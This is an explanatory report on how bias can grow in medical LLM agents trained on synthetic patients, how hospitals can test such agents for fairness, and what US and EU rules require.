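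Routine quality measures may miss the problem. Proskurina and colleagues retrained their model for five rounds on biographies that began with human text and continued with the model's own. The gap between women and men rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, but this means little because the researchers measured it on the training text, which had become more predictable. A general knowledge test eventually showed the damage, but after the first round the score had barely moved, while the gap had already grown to 15.8. With another way of generating the biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5, so bias does not always grow steadily.

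Fresh real data can prevent runaway growth if there is enough of it. In a simple model, let e be the error in a group's share, k the factor by which each round magnifies that error, c the new error that each round adds, and r the share of accurate real data. The error in the next round is

e′ = (1 − r)(k × e + c)

The error levels off only if (1 − r) × k is less than 1. If k is 1.4, real data must make up more than about 29% of each round's training set. The error keeps growing at 25%, but at 50% it settles at about 3.3 percentage points if each round introduces a new error of two points. Nobody knows these values for medical LLMs, so developers cannot use the calculation to decide how much real data to use. In the X-ray experiment, mixing in 25% to 75% real images countered the loss of women and of age variety, and larger shares worked better. Increasing the number of synthetic images did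 not help.

The real data must also keep including the group in question. In simulations with images of digits and faces, Wyllie and colleagues found that using half real data greatly slowed the decline. But people could also leave the simulations if the model worked poorly for them, which made the real data unequal too. A hospital could have the same problem if patients who get bad advice stop coming.

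Controlling the patient mix helps because a program that draws each patient's group resets the proportions in every round. Wyllie and colleagues tested a similar method, which keeps the groups in each training batch as equal in number as possible, and it usually made the models fairer. The method did not help with one dataset of faces because the generator could not produce adequate images of most racial groups. Resetting the proportions also does not stop stereotypes in the patients' details from growing.

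### What the LLM learned before

Stored cases and rules can strongly affect an Agent Hospital doctor's answers, even though its LLM never changes. With GPT-3.5 as the LLM, the cardiology agent correctly diagnosed only 9% of patients with rheumatic heart disease before training and 82% after. If stored cases can do that for a disease the agent almost always missed, they might also help it recognise heart attacks in women. But when a patient resembles no stored case and fits no stored rule, the agent can rely only on the LLM's original associations.

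Fine-tuning changes the LLM itself, but developers often limit how far it can move. The method that Lai and colleagues used includes a penalty for departing from the original model:

objective = reward − β × D(new model ‖ original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. The penalty protects the model's existing biases as well as its skills. Its effect here is probably small, because Lai and colleagues set β to 0.001. Raising the probability of a diagnosis from 10% to 90% would add a penalty of about 0.002, which is tiny if a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

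A more serious obstacle is that the reward depends only on answers to the training cases. If an association does not affect those answers, the reward does not penalize it. For example, a model could learn to diagnose women and men equally well and still treat women's reports of pain as less credible.

Some leftover associations may be harmless. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that a model's association between a name and social status doesn't reliably predict whether the model will act on it. A developer therefore doesn't need to erase every association, but does need to test the agent's decisions, especially on patients unlike those in its training set.

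### Better generators or better knowledge

Feedback loops and leftover associations are mainly problems of method. Developers can reset the mix in each round, keep adding real data, and write training cases that cover more kinds of decisions. Wrong combinations and overly tidy records require better knowledge of patients as well as better methods. A program can produce any combination of characteristics or pattern of missing information, but developers need data on real patients to know which ones are realistic.

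Missing knowledge is the main reason that controlling the patient mix fails to correct biased medical facts or protect groups that nobody listed. If nobody has studied how a disease appears in a group, or noticed that an agent fails that group, the developer doesn't know what to ask the generator for. Changing only a synthetic patient's race is also a problem, and fixing it requires knowing how race is related to housing, income and exposure. Even with perfect data, someone would still have to decide which of the resulting differences in care are fair.

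## How could a hospital show that a corrected agent is fair to real patients, and what does the law ask?

A hospital that buys an agent trained on controlled synthetic patients needs to test it on patients the generator didn't create. An agent can pass a test on the generator's patients because it has learned the generator's mistakes. In the earlier example, the agent that relied on chest pain would miss 20% of the generator's female patients with the heart condition, but 50% of the women with the condition who came to the hospital. Patients from a second generator are only a partly independent check, since most LLMs learn from much the same text.

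### From paired cases to patients in care

In the cheapest useful test, staff turn the hospital's own patient notes into counterfactual pairs. They change one detail in a note, such as insurance status or a phrase expressing doubt, and compare the agent's advice on the two versions. They can do this even for a group the hospital rarely sees, because they can write any identity into any note. But as the audits showed, these pairs can't expose an agent that recognises a disease only by the symptoms common in men, or one that gives the same bad advice on every version.

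Past records with known outcomes can expose both faults. The hospital gives the agent only what staff knew when the patient arrived and checks its advice against what happened later, as Jarrett and colleagues did with patients who deteriorated. The weak point is the outcome. Suppose two groups each include 100 ill patients, and the agent tends to recognise the same patients that doctors do:

| | Group A | Group B |
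|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom doctors diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Of these, missed by the agent | 9 | 6 |
| Ill patients whom doctors never diagnosed | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, missed by the agent | 7 | 28 |
| Miss rate according to the records | 10% | 10% |
| True miss rate | 16% | 34% |

The agent looks perfectly fair in the records, but the true gap is 18 percentage points. The hospital can avoid this error by using outcomes that staff would notice in any patient, such as death or an emergency admission within a week, or by testing a random sample of patients.

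Old records also lack some of the results that an agent working in steps may need. If the agent asks for a scan that nobody ordered, there is no result to give it. Records are therefore better suited to testing a single decision at arrival than a whole diagnostic conversation.

In silent running, the agent receives live data about current patients, and the hospital stores its advice without showing it to clinicians. This tests the agent on late results, half-finished notes and today's mix of patients, and its advice cannot affect the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. The hospital can also arrange follow-up tests for a random sample of patients, which provides some of the diagnoses missing from old records. Staff need a rule for emergencies, though, because withholding a warning that a patient may be dying would be hard to defend. Silent running can't show what a doctor would do with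 the advice, and the agent can't question the patient.

Only monitored use shows whether patients get fairer care, but its results are harder to interpret because the advice changes the outcomes. If the agent warns of sepsis and staff treat the patient early, the patient may recover so quickly that the warning looks like a false alarm. The best remedy is to switch the advice on for randomly chosen wards or weeks and compare the gap between patient groups when the advice is on with the gap when it is off.

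Suenghataiphorn and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 38 studies of bias in clinical LLMs, none of which directly assessed bias arising in deployment.

### How many patients a test needs

Suppose an agent misses 15% of ill patients in one group and 10% in another. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of ill patients it needs in each group is

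n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 680. Healthy patients say nothing about missed illness, so if 10% of patients are ill, the hospital needs about 6,800 patients per group. If 1% are ill, it needs 68,000.

Other questions need different numbers. These are approximate, and count only ill patients:

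| Question | Ill patients needed |
|---|---|
| Does the agent miss 15% in one version of a case and 10% in the other, if its answer changes in 10% of pairs? | 310, each in two versions |
| Does it miss 15% in one group and 10% in the other? | 680 per group |
| If it misses 10% in both groups, can the hospital rule out a gap of 5 points? | 620 per group |
| If it misses 10% in both groups, can the hospital rule out a gap of 2 points? | 3,850 per group |
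| Does showing its advice to doctors raise the miss rate from 10% to 15% in one group only? | 1,250 in each group with the advice, and 1,250 in each without it |

The third and fourth rows matter most to a hospital that wants to show fairness. A strict limit on the gap is expensive.

Hospitals often can't find this many patients from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of a hospital's 50,000 emergency patients a year, and 10% of its members are ill, the hospital sees 100 ill patients from that group a year and would need almost seven years to reach 680. Including more patients from the larger group would reduce the number needed, but even with an unlimited supply of them, the hospital would need 300 to 400 ill patients from the small group. With one year's data, it could reliably detect the problem only if the agent missed roughly 20% of ill patients in the small group, twice the rate in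 the larger group.

By the time a hospital had collected seven years of data, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. For common diseases, pooling results with other hospitals seems the best option. For rare ones, a hospital may have to rely on counterfactual pairs and on doctors who review each missed case. It should then report that it doesn't know whether the agent is fair to that group, which is different from finding "no significant difference".

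### What doctors do with biased advice

Randomized experiments give little support for the hope that doctors will catch whatever the tests miss. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of sudden breathing failure in written cases. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, the drop was 9.1 points, which was not significantly smaller.

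The form of an agent's advice may matter more than whether the agent explains it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and asked them to choose between medical help and the police. Without AI, their choices showed no bias against Black or Muslim men. When a biased model recommended the police more often for these men, participants followed it. When the model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response, their choices stayed unbiased.

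AI advice that nobody has deliberately biased can avoid adding to bias in physicians' decisions. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman, and then offered them advice from GPT-4. The physicians' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The gains were similar, but 50 physicians are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

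The first two experiments used strong biases that a careful reader might have noticed. If an agent missed 15% of ill patients in one group and 10% in another, the gap would be much harder for one doctor to notice. A doctor who treats 20 ill patients from the worse-served group in a year would expect the agent to miss three of them instead of two. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, employers and educators also seldom require or test doctors' ability to check an AI system for differences between groups. The hospital therefore has to look for the gap in its combined data.

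### The US rule on decision support tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation 45 CFR 92.210, found in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies this prohibition to tools such as agents. A hospital must not discriminate through its use of a "patient care decision support tool". It also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These two duties took effect on May 1, 2025.

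The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes a kidney function formula worked out on paper as well as an LLM agent. An agent that reads ordinary notes will almost always see the patient's age and sex. The regulation has no rule on whether a word in a note counts as an input variable, but a hospital would be unwise to assume it doesn't. Deleting race from the notes would not be a complete defence, because the general prohibition applies whatever the inputs are.

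The regulation does not require an audit, specify a measure of fairness or set a tolerable gap. Its list omits income, insurance and housing, although several audits found large effects for them. A hospital could therefore meet the duty to identify and reduce risks without running any of the tests described here, if a regulator accepted its efforts as reasonable.

A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. The US health department confirmed in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force (HHS, 2026).

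A second change may matter more for agents. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another, which would describe most bias in agents. The department will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, points out that the change is limited to Title VI, under which individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact since a 2001 Supreme Court decision.

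It is uncertain how far this affects Section 1557. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that plaintiffs have recently brought disparate-impact claims under it, and a commentary from the Milbank Memorial Fund argues that Congress based the section on disparate impact. A hospital's lawyers could reply that Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a claim about race should now require proof of intent. The duties to identify and reduce risk seem more secure, because they apply even if nobody has proved discrimination.

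Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include the data it learned from, its intended population, its known risks and how well it performs. A new federal rule, HTI-5, removes this requirement, as Pennic also reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The government aims to free developers from regulatory burdens and save $1.5 billion, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026).

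The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. After that, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find discrimination, but this federal programme will no longer require developers to supply the facts hospitals need to do so. A hospital can use the purchase contract to require the developer to supply them instead. For an agent trained on synthetic patients, the contract should also cover the target distribution, the generator and the source of the disease rates.

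A hospital can lose its federal funding for violations, but there is little sign that the government is looking for them. The press releases that HHS lists for its civil rights office from April 30 to July 29, 2026 cover matters such as ransomware and web accessibility, and none is about a decision support tool. This is weak evidence, because an investigation could be under way without an announcement.

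### The EU rule on sensitive data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for harmful biases and take steps to correct them. To do this, they may need sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act originally dealt with this problem in Article 10(5). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that paragraph's contents to a new Article 4a.

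Article 4a lets a developer process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not work effectively. The developer must record why it meets these conditions. It must also keep the data secure, give no other party access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

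The condition about synthetic data matters for the Agent Hospital proposal because a developer who argues that synthetic patients are enough to correct an agent weakens the case for using real patients' sensitive data to do so. The case for using real data to detect bias is much stronger, because a generator can't reveal symptoms or missed diagnoses that its developers don't know about.

The new article also covers hospitals that use an agent because, according to the preamble of the amending regulation, users of a system can introduce bias too. A European hospital may now use sensitive data to test its agent for bias under the same conditions as a developer, but according to the regulation, this extension creates no obligation to look for bias.

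The developers' own duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, which include many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Developers can already use Article 4a to prepare.

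The amended text doesn't settle how Article 10 applies to agents that learn as Agent Hospital's doctors do. When a developer builds a high-risk system without training a model, the article's data requirements apply only to the data used for testing. A company that rents an LLM and adds a case base of synthetic patients could argue that it has trained nothing, so nobody has to examine the case base for bias. A regulator could answer that the LLM is a trained model and that the stored cases serve as training data.

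The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to test an agent on small groups, because hospitals may need to pool their patients to have enough. Other grounds in EU privacy law, such as scientific research, might permit a shared dataset, but hospitals may disagree about when those grounds apply. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how biobanks under the same EU rules adopted different consent practices, partly because some data protection officers misread the law. A simpler solution is for each hospital to run the same test on its own patients and share only the numbers of ill patients and missed cases in each group.
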